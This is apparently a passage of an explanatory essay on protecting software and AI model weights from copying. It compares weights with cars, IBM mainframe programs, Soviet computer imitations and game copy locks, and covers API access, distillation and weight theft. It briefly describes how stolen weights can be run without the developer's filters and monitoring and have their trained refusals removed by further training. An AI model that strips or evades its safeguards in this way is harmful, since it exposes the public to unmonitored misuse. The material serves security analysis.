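# Technical protection against unauthorised copying of software and AI model weights

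## What can be copied and what can stop it

A technical barrier against copying is a mechanism in or around a product that, without a court's help, prevents people from copying the product or using the copy, or makes doing so more expensive. Software companies have long put such barriers on the programs they sell. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision, because a trained AI model is also a file. Making a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, but copying the finished file costs very little. Whether developers would and could protect these files depends on what a copier wants to take and who the copier is.

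### Code, weights and inference

Software consists of instructions for a computer and the data those instructions need. Programmers write the instructions as source code, which other programmers can read and change. A compiler then translates the source code into a program that a computer can run directly but a person can barely read. Buyers usually receive only this compiled version, which they can run and copy without understanding how it works.

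An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot needs some ordinary code to run, but its abilities come from its weights. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model works through examples, and the final values are the model weights. The 70 billion weights of one Llama model fill 140 gigabytes because each takes up two bytes (Willison, 2023, citing a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy). Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores 2.8 trillion weights in about 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte each.

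Anyone can look inside that file because K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights. Developers have been free to download, modify and host the model themselves since July 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026). The file contains tables of numbers. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) points out in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that a programmer can adjust or compress these numbers but cannot read them line by line like source code. Weights resemble a compiled program in that a copier can use them without understanding them.

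Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. None of this depends on who owns the computer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), names only two other things a thief would need: enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

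Within days of K3's release, a user of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, loaded the model's file onto two machines with eight Nvidia chips each. Using publicly available software, the user had the model ready to answer about 13 minutes after starting it. It then produced 16.8 tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 12 words, a second for a single request.

Hardware limits who can run K3. The model contains 896 specialised sub-networks, and although only 16 of them process any one token, the machine must keep all of them quickly accessible. According to a rough calculation in 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, just holding the file in memory would take at least 25 Mac mini computers with 64 gigabytes each. That excludes nearly every household, but not a large company or a government. The model's size is a by-product of its design,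 which Moonshot did not choose as a way to keep people from running it.

### The file, the know-how and the behaviour

A copier can take the file itself, the know-how behind it (the methods and designs that went into the product), or its behaviour (what the product does when someone uses it). Taking the file produces a copy, a duplicate of the program or weights that does what the original does. A copier who takes only know-how or behaviour still has to build an imitation, a separately made product that behaves like the original. Computer chess has a clear case of each.

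Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop in the open. It combines hand-written code, which searches through possible moves, with a small neural network that helps judge positions. The German company ChessBase sold two products, Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, containing modified versions of it. In *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*, Stockfish's developers complained that few buyers knew what they were paying for. In *Fat Fritz is not the Only Ripoff*, the chess website Lichess described Fat Fritz 2 as a lightly edited clone. A program edited in this way is still a copy rather than an imitation, because the seller started from the original program and got nearly all of its strength for free.

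Someone who knows how a program was made can build a similar one without copying its weights. Google DeepMind published the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, but did not release the trained network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Leela Chess Zero as a separate open-source project that follows AlphaZero's principles and is trained by a distributed network of contributors. Those contributors had to supply the computing themselves.

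An example of copying behaviour is a neural network that researchers trained to approximate Stockfish 16, using a large set of positions that Stockfish had evaluated. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search program into a network, where distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The network reached grandmaster level against human opponents online. But *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the paper on the experiment, reports that the network did not fully close the gap to Stockfish and ran too slowly to do well in computer tournaments. Leela's networks were stronger even without searching ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because Leela's contributors were trying to build the best possible player and these researchers were not. Still, only the copied file provided the original's strength without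 new training.

The same division applies to AI models, and a developer cannot protect weights, architecture and behaviour equally well. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights. It is far less information, so an engineer can memorise it, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Few people need to read the full weights, and moving terabytes of data is easier to notice. Behaviour is even harder to withhold because the developer sells it. *MirageNet* (2026), a paper on protecting models that run on users' own devices, assumes that an attacker who can no longer steal the model directly will send it questions and train a replica on the answers.

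### Four ways of stopping a copier

Besides technical barriers, makers rely on secrecy, on law, and on offers that are better than the copy. Many combine them.

Secrecy keeps a copier from learning something. It suits know-how, which technical barriers cannot protect once a person has understood it. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because many technical barriers depend on a small secret such as a password or an encryption key. The practical difference is that a company can replace a password after it leaks, while a rival who has learned a method will still know it.

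The law acts mostly after the copying, and against someone a court can reach. Stockfish's developers had little else to rely on, because they had published their chess program for anyone to use and change. Its licence, the GNU General Public License, allowed ChessBase to distribute modified versions under certain conditions. The developers sued in Munich in 2021, alleging that the company had repeatedly broken those conditions. In the settlement, they agreed that ChessBase could distribute the program in future, and ChessBase made a number of concessions to respect the licence, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022). The law gave the developers a remedy because the copier was a known company with a public product. An anonymous thief or a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to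 sue.

A maker can make copying unattractive, without preventing it, by charging less than a copy would cost to run or by supplying updates and support that a copy lacks. Moonshot's K3 is an unusually clear example, because the copy is free and legal. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips, which 快刀青衣 prices at over 17 million yuan, whereas a small business can pay Moonshot a few thousand to some tens of thousands of yuan a month for answers from the same model. Most customers will choose the service, but a cloud company that already owns the chips might instead run K3 itself and sell it to others in competition with Moonshot. The licence therefore permits most commercial use but sets extra terms for outside services above a certain revenue or number of users.

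### Is API access a technical barrier?

Most leading developers keep their model weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The customer's software sends a request over the network, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and only the answer comes back. This arrangement seems to serve as a barrier to copying, a form of secrecy and a business model.

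K3 helps to separate selling API access from keeping weights secret. Moonshot charges for API access to K3, but anyone can download the model, so the API is purely a business model and does not protect the weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute for leading models. At the other extreme, the *International AI Safety Report* lists "fully closed" models, which are kept secret and not offered to outside users at all.

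A closed model with a public API lies between these. Its weights stay secret because the servers return answers but refuse requests for the file. This mechanism is a technical barrier by the definition at the start of this section. Customers use the model through the API, and some developers also let them fine-tune it, that is, train it further for their own purposes, without giving them the weights.

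This barrier protects the file but not the model's behaviour, since each answer sold could be used to train an imitation. It also does not stop an employee with access to the servers, or an intruder who has acquired an employee's access. RAND therefore recommends copy-resistant interfaces inside the company as well, so that staff can use the weights without being able to read them all out. The developer cannot simply disconnect the servers, because paying customers need them online.

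### Who copies, and what the maker loses

Software companies have traditionally worried about customers copying their programs. When someone copies a program instead of buying it, the maker may lose a sale, but only if that person would otherwise have paid. Customers of a closed AI model never receive its weights, so they can copy only the model's behaviour.

A rival can do more damage. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, argues that a competitor with a stolen model could serve it at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the original developer's advantage entirely. "Entirely" is probably too strong for a company that also has customers, staff and a better model in training. But the developer's lead would shrink much faster than if the rival had learned only its methods, because the rival would not have to pay for training.

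Employees can take the file or the know-how for themselves, or for a rival, a criminal group or a state. RAND interviewed 32 experts, and those who discussed insiders generally considered them a significant source of risk. The same study lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways an outsider might obtain weights.

The remaining copiers are criminals and states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals who want money to highly resourced state operations. The RAND study, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, grades defences on a five-step scale by which of these attackers they can withstand. A state stands to gain time, since a successful theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. The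 law offers little protection against a state, and neither does a cheap subscription if the state wants to use the model where the developer cannot monitor it or cut it off.

Theft of model weights can do harm beyond the developer's commercial loss. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and run filters and monitoring on their servers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can remove much of the trained refusal with further training. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Nobody could recall those copies. Other people would bear much of the resulting harm, so a developer that counts only its own lost sales will spend too little on preventing it.

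As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But RAND had already counted at least one leak, and arguably two, involving models that were among the most capable of their time.

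## Replication cost: cars, early computers and AI models compared

The first-copy cost of a product is the cost of making the first working unit, including work such as designing a car or training an AI model. The replication cost is the cost of making one more working unit. When the first-copy cost is high and the replication cost is low, someone who copies the product can avoid nearly all of what the maker spent.

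Cheap duplication alone does not make copying worthwhile. The copier may have to get past a barrier, will need something to run the copy on, and may face a lawsuit or prison. Copying pays when

*cost of duplicating + cost of breaking the barrier + cost of running the copy + expected penalty < value of the copy*

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine counts as $100,000. The value of the copy depends on who wants it. People who could buy the product will rarely value a copy at more than the price. A rival that wants to sell the product might value a copy at up to the full first-copy cost, because it would otherwise have to develop its own.

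A technical barrier directly raises only one of the four costs. If any of the other three already exceeds the value of the copy, the maker does not need a barrier. Carmakers still do not need one, and computer companies did not for a long time.

### Cars

Jaguar Land Rover invested £1 billion in the second generation of the Evoque, a small luxury SUV, according to its press release *New Range Rover Evoque* (2018). The figure covers research, development, design, engineering and manufacturing, so part of it paid for the ability to make many cars, not just the first. The company also placed contracts worth over £4 billion with British suppliers. By the fifth year of production, the factory that built the first generation had more than 4,000 workers and finished an Evoque every 170 seconds, according to Jaguar Land Rover's *Range Rover Evoque Hits Five Years of UK Production*.

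With its factory and suppliers already in place, Jaguar Land Rover can make another Evoque for less than it charges, which in China was around 375,800 yuan ($55,800) according to Caixin Global's *Jaguar Land Rover Wins Case Against Chinese Copycat — in China* (2019). A rival could not make one for anything near that price, because it would first have to equip a factory and find suppliers for thousands of parts, paying much of the first-copy cost again. The replication cost of a car therefore depends on who makes the copy. This is the main reason carmakers can sell to anybody, including each other, without worrying about exact duplicates.

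Carmakers buy each other's cars and take them apart to learn which parts a rival chose, how the parts fit together and roughly what they cost. They still have to develop and manufacture their own car to profit from what they learn.

The Landwind X7 shows how closely a rival can imitate a car this way. The Chinese company Jiangling Motors unveiled it at the Guangzhou motor show in November 2014, four years after Jaguar Land Rover showed the Evoque at the same event. The X7 looked almost identical to the Evoque and sold for about a third of the price. But it was only an imitation, because Jiangling had to build its own car underneath.

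Jaguar Land Rover had trouble finding a law that covered this, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Jaguar Land Rover v LandWind*. The company had filed a Chinese design patent in 2011, but the patent authorities cancelled it because the company had already exhibited the car in 2010. (Jiangling also lost its design patent on the X7, because the design did not differ significantly from the Evoque's.) A Beijing court then rejected a copyright claim because the Evoque's exterior was not artistic enough to be a work of art. Only a claim of unfair competition succeeded. In March 2019 the court found that Jiangling had copied five distinctive features, ordered it to stop making and selling the X7, and awarded Jaguar Land Rover 1.5 million yuan. A higher court upheld both rulings in May 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Land Rover v. Jiangling* (2021).

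The damages were about the price of four Evoques. The order to stop production was a more serious penalty, but it came more than four years after the launch, and Caixin Global reported that sales of the X7 had already fallen 76% year on year. A company that expected this outcome in 2014 would not have been much deterred. Jaguar Land Rover was better protected by the fact that Jiangling could copy only the look of the car and had to supply the rest itself.

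Cars nevertheless have locks to prevent theft. Theft differs from copying because a thief deprives the owner of the car and does not create a second one. The best-studied of these locks is the engine immobiliser, which blocks the car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition. This stops thieves from hot-wiring the car (starting it by connecting the wires by hand). The European Union required an immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998.

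Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used that rule to measure the device's effect by comparing the theft rates of cars built in different years. The rule applied only to new cars, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. Comparing total thefts before and after the rule would have been misleading, because car theft had risen steeply in the early 1990s for other reasons. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the device cut Dutch car theft by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008, even after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars without immobilisers, as many did in the first ten years. Preventing each theft cost about 1,500 euros, a fraction of what a theft costs society.

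The immobiliser achieved this without being unbreakable. At first, thieves could hardly defeat it and had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years they found a way to reprogram a car's electronics so that the engine would start without the original key, but this required preparation and technical knowledge that an occasional thief would lack. Regulation also mattered. In the United States, which had no such rule, only about a third of the cars on the road had an immobiliser twenty years after its introduction, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands.

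Manufacturers also lock a car's control units, the small computers that manage its engine, brakes and other systems, partly to prevent reprogramming. A locked unit accepts only software the manufacturer has approved, which makes it harder for a thief or an owner to tamper with the car. The lock may also keep a rival from reading the software, but the software is of limited use without the car, and the rival would still need a factory to build cars.

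### Mainframe software

In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of large computers that could all run the same programs. The project cost IBM an estimated $5 billion, according to the website History of Computer Communications. Customers paid for the machines and got the software free. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* says IBM provided free programs to encourage customers to buy its machines and to help them solve their problems.

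*Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (Computer History Museum, 1985) describes how this arrangement worked. Williams and Grad were members of the IBM task force that later ended it. IBM sorted its programs into four types. Type one was the software that ran the machine, and type two was applications, such as programs for insurance companies. IBM staff wrote type three for a particular customer, and customers wrote type four themselves. All four were free to any customer and appeared in one catalogue, with IBM acting as the library. Customers also exchanged programs through SHARE, a user group that companies with IBM machines had founded in 1955.

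Customers gave away programs that had cost them money to write. Williams thought that programmers enjoyed the recognition, although some regretted it when strangers began calling them at home about faults. Grad recalled that nobody felt cheated, since nobody was making money from the programs. He said that on IBM's smaller machines, a long catalogue impressed customers so much that it almost didn't matter whether a given program worked.

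IBM could afford this because it was, in Williams's words, charging for everything "in the price of the hardware". Duplicating a program took only a reel of tape or a box of punched cards, but running the copy required a compatible computer. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) notes in its history of the period that hardware was the expensive part of early computing and that in 1969 there was virtually no market for applications software. Anyone who could use a copied IBM program had almost certainly paid IBM already. The scarcity of compatible computers limited who could use copies, and each program that spread gave people another reason to get one of those computers.

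IBM began to price much of its software separately in 1969, a change the industry called unbundling. It did so because of antitrust pressure, not copying. A competitor, Control Data Corporation, had already sued, and IBM feared another suit from the US government. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, Humphrey, who had run IBM's programming, recalls the lawyers warning that a monopolist broke the law if it made customers take one product to get another. Williams said that IBM would have delayed the change another five years if it could. The company kept its operating systems free because nobody could run the hardware without them.

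Once IBM charged separately for a program, an unauthorised copy could lose IBM a sale. Amy Thomas, a copyright researcher, has traced IBM's response using a memoir by Humphrey and the company's archives. The task force considered encrypting the programs and locking each one to a single machine, but rejected both as "inconvenient for users and expensive for IBM". It also thought copyright might be weak protection, so it relied on a contract, a licence that both IBM and the customer signed. The customer never became the owner of the software, but the fairly generous terms allowed customers to make backup copies, study how a program worked, and modify it or merge it with other software.

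This is an early case of a company considering technical barriers and deciding against them, and the decision looks sensible. IBM's customers were organisations that it knew by name and visited regularly, and they depended on it for repairs and for their next machine. They had a lot to lose by breaking a contract, so the expected penalty was high enough to deter them without a technical barrier.

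### The Soviet copies

IBM could restrain customers who needed its goodwill more easily than a government that could build its own computers. In the 1960s, Soviet planners chose to adopt the logic design and software of the System/360 for a family of machines called Ryad, or the Unified System. They wanted to shorten development and save resources, according to a document in the National Security Archive's collection, and also to make Eastern Europe less dependent on Western suppliers. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, dates the first leak of the decision to about 1964. The official history places the decision in December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia to develop the machines together.

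The Soviet bloc engineers who built the Ryad computers may have started from a stolen machine. Time magazine reported that agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had "evidently spirited away an IBM 360 from West Germany" in the late 1960s. Even with a machine to study, engineers had to work out the design and factories had to make every component, so the Ryad computers were imitations. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, a survey published in ACM Computing Surveys in June 1978, calls the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. But because the new machines followed IBM's logic, they could run duplicates of IBM's programs, and those duplicates cost almost nothing to make.

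The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* describes the programme as in serious trouble, at least three years behind schedule and several years away from large-scale production. By 1978 the RYAD computers were in production but backward by Western and Japanese standards, although the survey still described them as of great political and economic importance. The Soviet bloc had paid for engineers and factories in several countries to get computers that were a generation behind. A state could overcome the protection that scarce hardware provided, but only slowly and at great expense.

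### Microcomputers

Cheap computers removed this lock. From 1975, the American company MITS sold hobbyists the Altair, a small computer that an individual could afford. Bill Gates, Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff wrote a version of the programming language BASIC for it, and MITS sold the program and paid them royalties. Hobbyists copied the paper tapes that held the program and passed the copies around.

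Gates (1976), in *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, complained that fewer than 10% of Altair owners had bought BASIC, and that most of the hundreds of people who said they used it had not paid. The first version took two months, but the three programmers then spent most of a year improving it and writing manuals. Gates valued the computer time at more than $40,000 and wrote that royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work. The 10% figure probably overstates the copying somewhat, since some Altair owners may not have used BASIC. Still, every term on the left of the copier's condition had fallen to almost nothing, because a tape cost little, no barrier protected the program, the hobbyist already owned the machine, and nobody was likely to sue.

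Copying does far more harm to a company that sells only software than to one that sells the machine it runs on. Gates and Allen had only software to sell, whereas MITS, like IBM, sold machines, and BASIC made its machines more useful whether or not the owner had paid for the program. By Gates's account, MITS only broke even on software anyway.

Gates had no technical remedy, and asked hobby clubs to expel people who resold copies. Software companies later turned to copy protection. In the meantime, a computer manufacturer tested whether it could copy another's programs outright.

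Franklin Computer Corporation copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs so that its ACE 100 computer could run software written for the Apple II. According to the judgment in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (Sloviter, 1983), the copies were virtually identical to Apple's programs, and one still contained the name of James Huston, an Apple programmer. Franklin admitted the copying, but claimed that it could not feasibly have written its own versions because existing Apple II software relied on too many exact locations inside the programs. Franklin's engineer had spent 30 to 40 hours studying whether one program could be rewritten, but had never tried to rewrite it. Apple pointed to other companies that had written compatible operating programs.

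Apple estimated that the programs had taken 46 person-months and over $740,000 to produce. That was less than $2 for each of the more than 400,000 Apple II computers it had sold. Franklin had sold fewer than 1,000 computers, so the same expense would have added more than $740 to each. A smaller company therefore saves more per machine by avoiding the first-copy cost. It was also unclear whether Franklin would face any penalty. The trial court refused to stop the copying in 1982 because it doubted that copyright covered such programs, and the appeal court did not reverse that decision until August 1983.

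Companies that wanted to make computers compatible with IBM's 1981 personal computer could buy most of the same components, because IBM had bought them from manufacturers that would sell to anyone. The main obstacle was the BIOS, a small program on a chip that starts the computer and lets other software use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had printed the BIOS code in a technical manual, but copyright protected it. To avoid infringing that copyright, Compaq and later Phoenix Technologies used a clean-room method. One group of engineers studied the original and wrote a description of what it did. A separate group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description.

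The result was an imitation that did the same job without duplicating IBM's code, and copyright protects code but not its function. IBM's own history of the System/360 mentions the company's "decision to allow clones" of its first personal computer, which it credits with launching the PC industry, but IBM had little control over clones that used a clean-room BIOS. Unlike Franklin, the companies that built them had to pay programmers to create a new BIOS, but they could then put it in as many machines as they liked.

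### A one-terabyte model

An AI model with one trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte, about two-thirds the size of Moonshot's K3. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, somewhat less than the £1 billion (about $1.3 billion at the time) that Jaguar Land Rover invested in the new Evoque. The full cost of the first copy is higher, because a developer also pays for researchers and failed experiments. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That sum includes the computing used to serve customers, so it does not show the cost of any one model, but it gives an idea of how much a copier could avoid spending.

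A second copy of the file costs almost nothing by comparison. A portable drive large enough to hold it costs a few hundred dollars at most, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours. Only Jaguar Land Rover can build another Evoque at Jaguar Land Rover's replication cost, and a rival carmaker would need years and a factory to do so. But anyone who can access the file can copy it for the same few hundred dollars as its developer.

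Running the model is much more expensive than storing it. The machine has to hold all the weights in fast memory, along with the text it is working on. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough. Epoch AI puts the price of such chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so eight would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A copier could also rent all eight for $32 an hour, assuming $4 an hour for each chip, or about $280,000 for a year of continuous use.

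| Product | First copy | One more copy | What a user needs to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range Rover Evoque | £1 billion, including some manufacturing | A factory, suppliers and thousands of workers | A driver and fuel |
| IBM mainframe program, 1960s | Programmers' salaries | A reel of tape | A compatible mainframe |
| Fourteen Apple II programs | Over $740,000 | A chip or a floppy disk | A personal computer |
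| One-terabyte AI model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A portable drive | At least eight data-centre chips, bought or rented |

The cost of each answer depends heavily on how many people use the copy. To produce a token, the chips must read a large part of the model from memory, which takes much of the time. When they handle many requests at once, they can use the same reading for several of them, so a single user leaves most of the capacity unused. The person who loaded K3 onto sixteen chips got 16.8 tokens a second, or about 60,000 an hour. At the same assumed rent, an hour costs $64 and produces roughly 43,000 words. Continuous use would cost about $46,000 a month, many times what Moonshot charges a small business for answers from the same model. A company with thousands of customers could spread the rent across them, as the developer does.

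### How far the mainframe comparison holds

Model weights seem to partly resemble the software of the 1960s, which was cheap to copy but needed an expensive machine to run. Hardware costs keep households and small firms from running copies of at least the largest models. If these costs kept out most copiers, developers might not need many technical barriers, but the two cases differ in several ways.

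IBM sold the machines its programs ran on. When a customer copied a program, IBM had already been paid for the hardware, and wider use of the program helped it sell more machines. Most AI developers do not sell the chips that run their models. A thief who runs stolen weights pays Nvidia or a cloud company, and the developer gets nothing. In this respect AI developers resemble Gates and Allen rather than IBM, even though their models need a machine that costs as much as a house.

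The hardware needed to run a copied model is also easier to get than a mainframe was. Companies could rent time on mainframes, but there were few suppliers, and the supplier was often IBM itself. Someone who copies a model today can choose among many cloud companies, whose chips run any model that fits on them. Epoch AI says that demand for these chips still exceeds supply, but it also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year.

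Governments have tried to use this scarcity as a barrier. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits what Chinese companies can run as well as what they can train. Some chips get through anyway. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The restriction also hinders training far more than it hinders the use of a stolen model. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is a serious handicap for training a leading model. But running such a model takes perhaps eight to a few dozen chips per copy, so the data centre could run a great many copies. A state that steals weights today can run them on computers it already has, whereas the Soviet Union had to manufacture an imitation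 of the System/360 before it could use IBM's software.

Someone who copies a model can also shrink it. Storing each weight in half a byte, as Moonshot does with K3, would reduce the one-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes and halve the number of chips needed to hold it. Rounding the weights this way can make the model's answers somewhat worse, and they can only be rounded so far. Someone who stole the largest models would still need data-centre hardware, but perhaps less of it than the developer uses.

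### Falling inference prices

The price of inference is also falling, much faster than the price of mainframes ever did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of AI performance at different times. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question.

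The cost of running the one-terabyte model will almost certainly not fall at this rate, which would cut the $280,000 a year to about $22,000 after twelve months. Roodman and Bye compare whichever model is cheapest at each date, and much of the decline comes from newer models that reach the same score with less computing. A thief with last year's file does not benefit from those models, and his costs fall only as chips become cheaper and programmers find faster ways to run the same weights. According to the article, the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing.

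Other estimates are lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Prices for the same model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, or roughly 10%. This is the closest available measure of how costs change for someone who keeps using one file, although posted prices reflect sellers' pricing decisions as well as their inference costs. On this measure, the $280,000 would fall to about $250,000. After adjusting for quality improvements, Zhu found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half.

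Even the adjusted figure is sensitive to how it is measured. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the estimate changed by 0.49 log points a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before answering and so use many more tokens. Earlier studies also disagreed widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that put the decline at 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on a different one.

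The relevant figure depends on whether we are measuring what a stolen model costs to run or what it is worth. The cost of running a particular file probably falls slowly, by nearer to Zhu's 10% than to a factor of 13. The file's value falls much faster, because a would-be copier can soon get the same performance legally from a cheaper model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models on several tests. Roodman and Bye find that prices drop fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at about 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

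A copier who wants to save money has little reason to steal an AI model, because the official service is usually cheaper than running a private copy, and waiting a year is cheaper still. But to a state, or a rival with chips and customers, a leading model may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars on the day it is finished, while the hardware to run it costs perhaps a few hundred thousand. A rival in a country with effective courts also has to consider the penalty, but for a state the only large obstacle is getting hold of the weights.

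A stolen weights file loses most of its value to a rival within a year or two, so a barrier that delayed the rival for that long would prevent most of the developer's commercial loss. The immobiliser held out for about ten years. How long a stolen model could be used to cause harm is less predictable. A model that can find flaws in software remains dangerous until defenders have used better models to find and fix the same flaws.

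## Copy protection on software in the user's hands

Bill Gates could only complain when hobbyists copied his BASIC, because a copied tape worked exactly like a purchased one. Later software companies added copy protection, usually a copy lock. A copy lock makes the program check for something that a plain duplicate lacks, such as a mark on the original disk or permission from the maker's server, and stop if the check fails. People can still duplicate the file, but the duplicate is useless until someone defeats the check.

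### What the locks check

In the early 1980s most programs came on floppy disks. Computers copied a disk block by block, so publishers put an irregularity on the original that an ordinary drive could not write. A reader's comment on the website OS/2 Museum describes an installer from Lotus, the maker of the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, that looked for both a signature and a bad block on the disk. Customers could install version 2.01 of 1-2-3 on a hard drive, but the installer then marked the floppy as used until they uninstalled the program, according to *Unusual copies of Lotus 1-2-3 2.01?*, a discussion among software collectors. People got around this kind of protection with copying tools that reproduced the irregularity, or with altered versions of the program that skipped the check.

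A dongle is a small device that plugs into the computer and gives the program an answer it needs to continue. Dongles are harder to duplicate than disks, but the software maker has to pay for one for each customer, so they mostly suit expensive professional software. Someone can defeat a dongle by writing software that gives the same answers, or by removing the program's check for the dongle.

Serial keys cost the maker almost nothing. The customer types in a number and the program tests whether it fits a secret formula. But a valid number works for anyone, so customers can pass it on with the disk. Someone who works out the formula can produce as many new numbers as they like.

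Online activation deals with shared numbers by having the maker's server record how many machines have used each one. In 2008, Electronic Arts allowed buyers of its game Spore to install it only three times. The limit did little against crackers, the people who remove copy protection, because they could take the activation check out of the program. One group released a working copy of Spore four days before the game went on sale.

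Some games contact a server throughout play. If the server only confirms that the customer has paid, a cracker can remove this check too. A game is much harder to copy if its server does part of the work, such as storing the player's progress or controlling opponents, because the copier never receives that part and would have to write a replacement. API access to an AI model is the extreme case, since the server does all the work.

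Denuvo, an Austrian company, has sold the best-known copy protection for PC games since 2014. Its server issues each copy of a game a ticket based partly on the hardware of the buyer's computer, and the game runs only on a machine that matches the ticket. A cracker cannot easily remove the check because Denuvo builds it into the game's own code. Parts of that code run inside a virtual machine, a program that acts as a processor with its own instructions, which the cracker has to decipher first. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, few people have the skill, patience and free time to do this without pay.

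### One break serves every later copier

All these locks are vulnerable because the check runs on a machine the user owns. The user can examine the program while it runs, change it, or change what it can detect about the computer. A lock can make this very laborious, but as long as the whole program is on the user's machine, the lock can only hide what a copier needs.

The other difficulty is that only one person has to defeat a copy lock. That person can publish the cracked copy, and people with no technical skill can then use it. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about copy protection, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". A copy lock that stops 99.99% of users may therefore be worthless if one of the others shares a cracked copy, whereas a car immobiliser that stops 99% of thieves is excellent, because a thief who defeats one gets a single car and has to start again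 with the next.

A single crack of a game can spread widely. In October 2026, the Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents large game companies, told the US government how pirated games reach users, as Van der Sar reports in *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker 'voices38'*. An anonymous cracker called voices38 publishes an unlocked game, "repackers" compress it for easier downloading, and file-sharing sites distribute it. One repacker's website, FitGirl, received 41.77 million visits in August 2026.

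The ESA also estimated that FitGirl's versions of its members' games had caused $1.08 billion in losses between March and August. It counted about 15.5 million users sharing the games and multiplied that number by a retail price of $69.99. The estimate is surely far too high, because the ESA assumed that every user would otherwise have paid full price.

### The darknet argument

Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), turned the one-break problem into a general argument. The four worked at Microsoft, although they wrote in their own names. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share digital files without permission, from handing over floppy disks to using file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

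1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed file in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy files if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

If all three hold, a lock has to be perfect to prevent copying, since a single unlocked copy will spread to everyone who wants it. Biddle and colleagues thought no lock would be perfect. Experts would break it, or the file would leak before the maker applied it.

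The third assumption is much safer now than when they wrote, because most people then still connected through slow telephone modems. The other two need some qualification.

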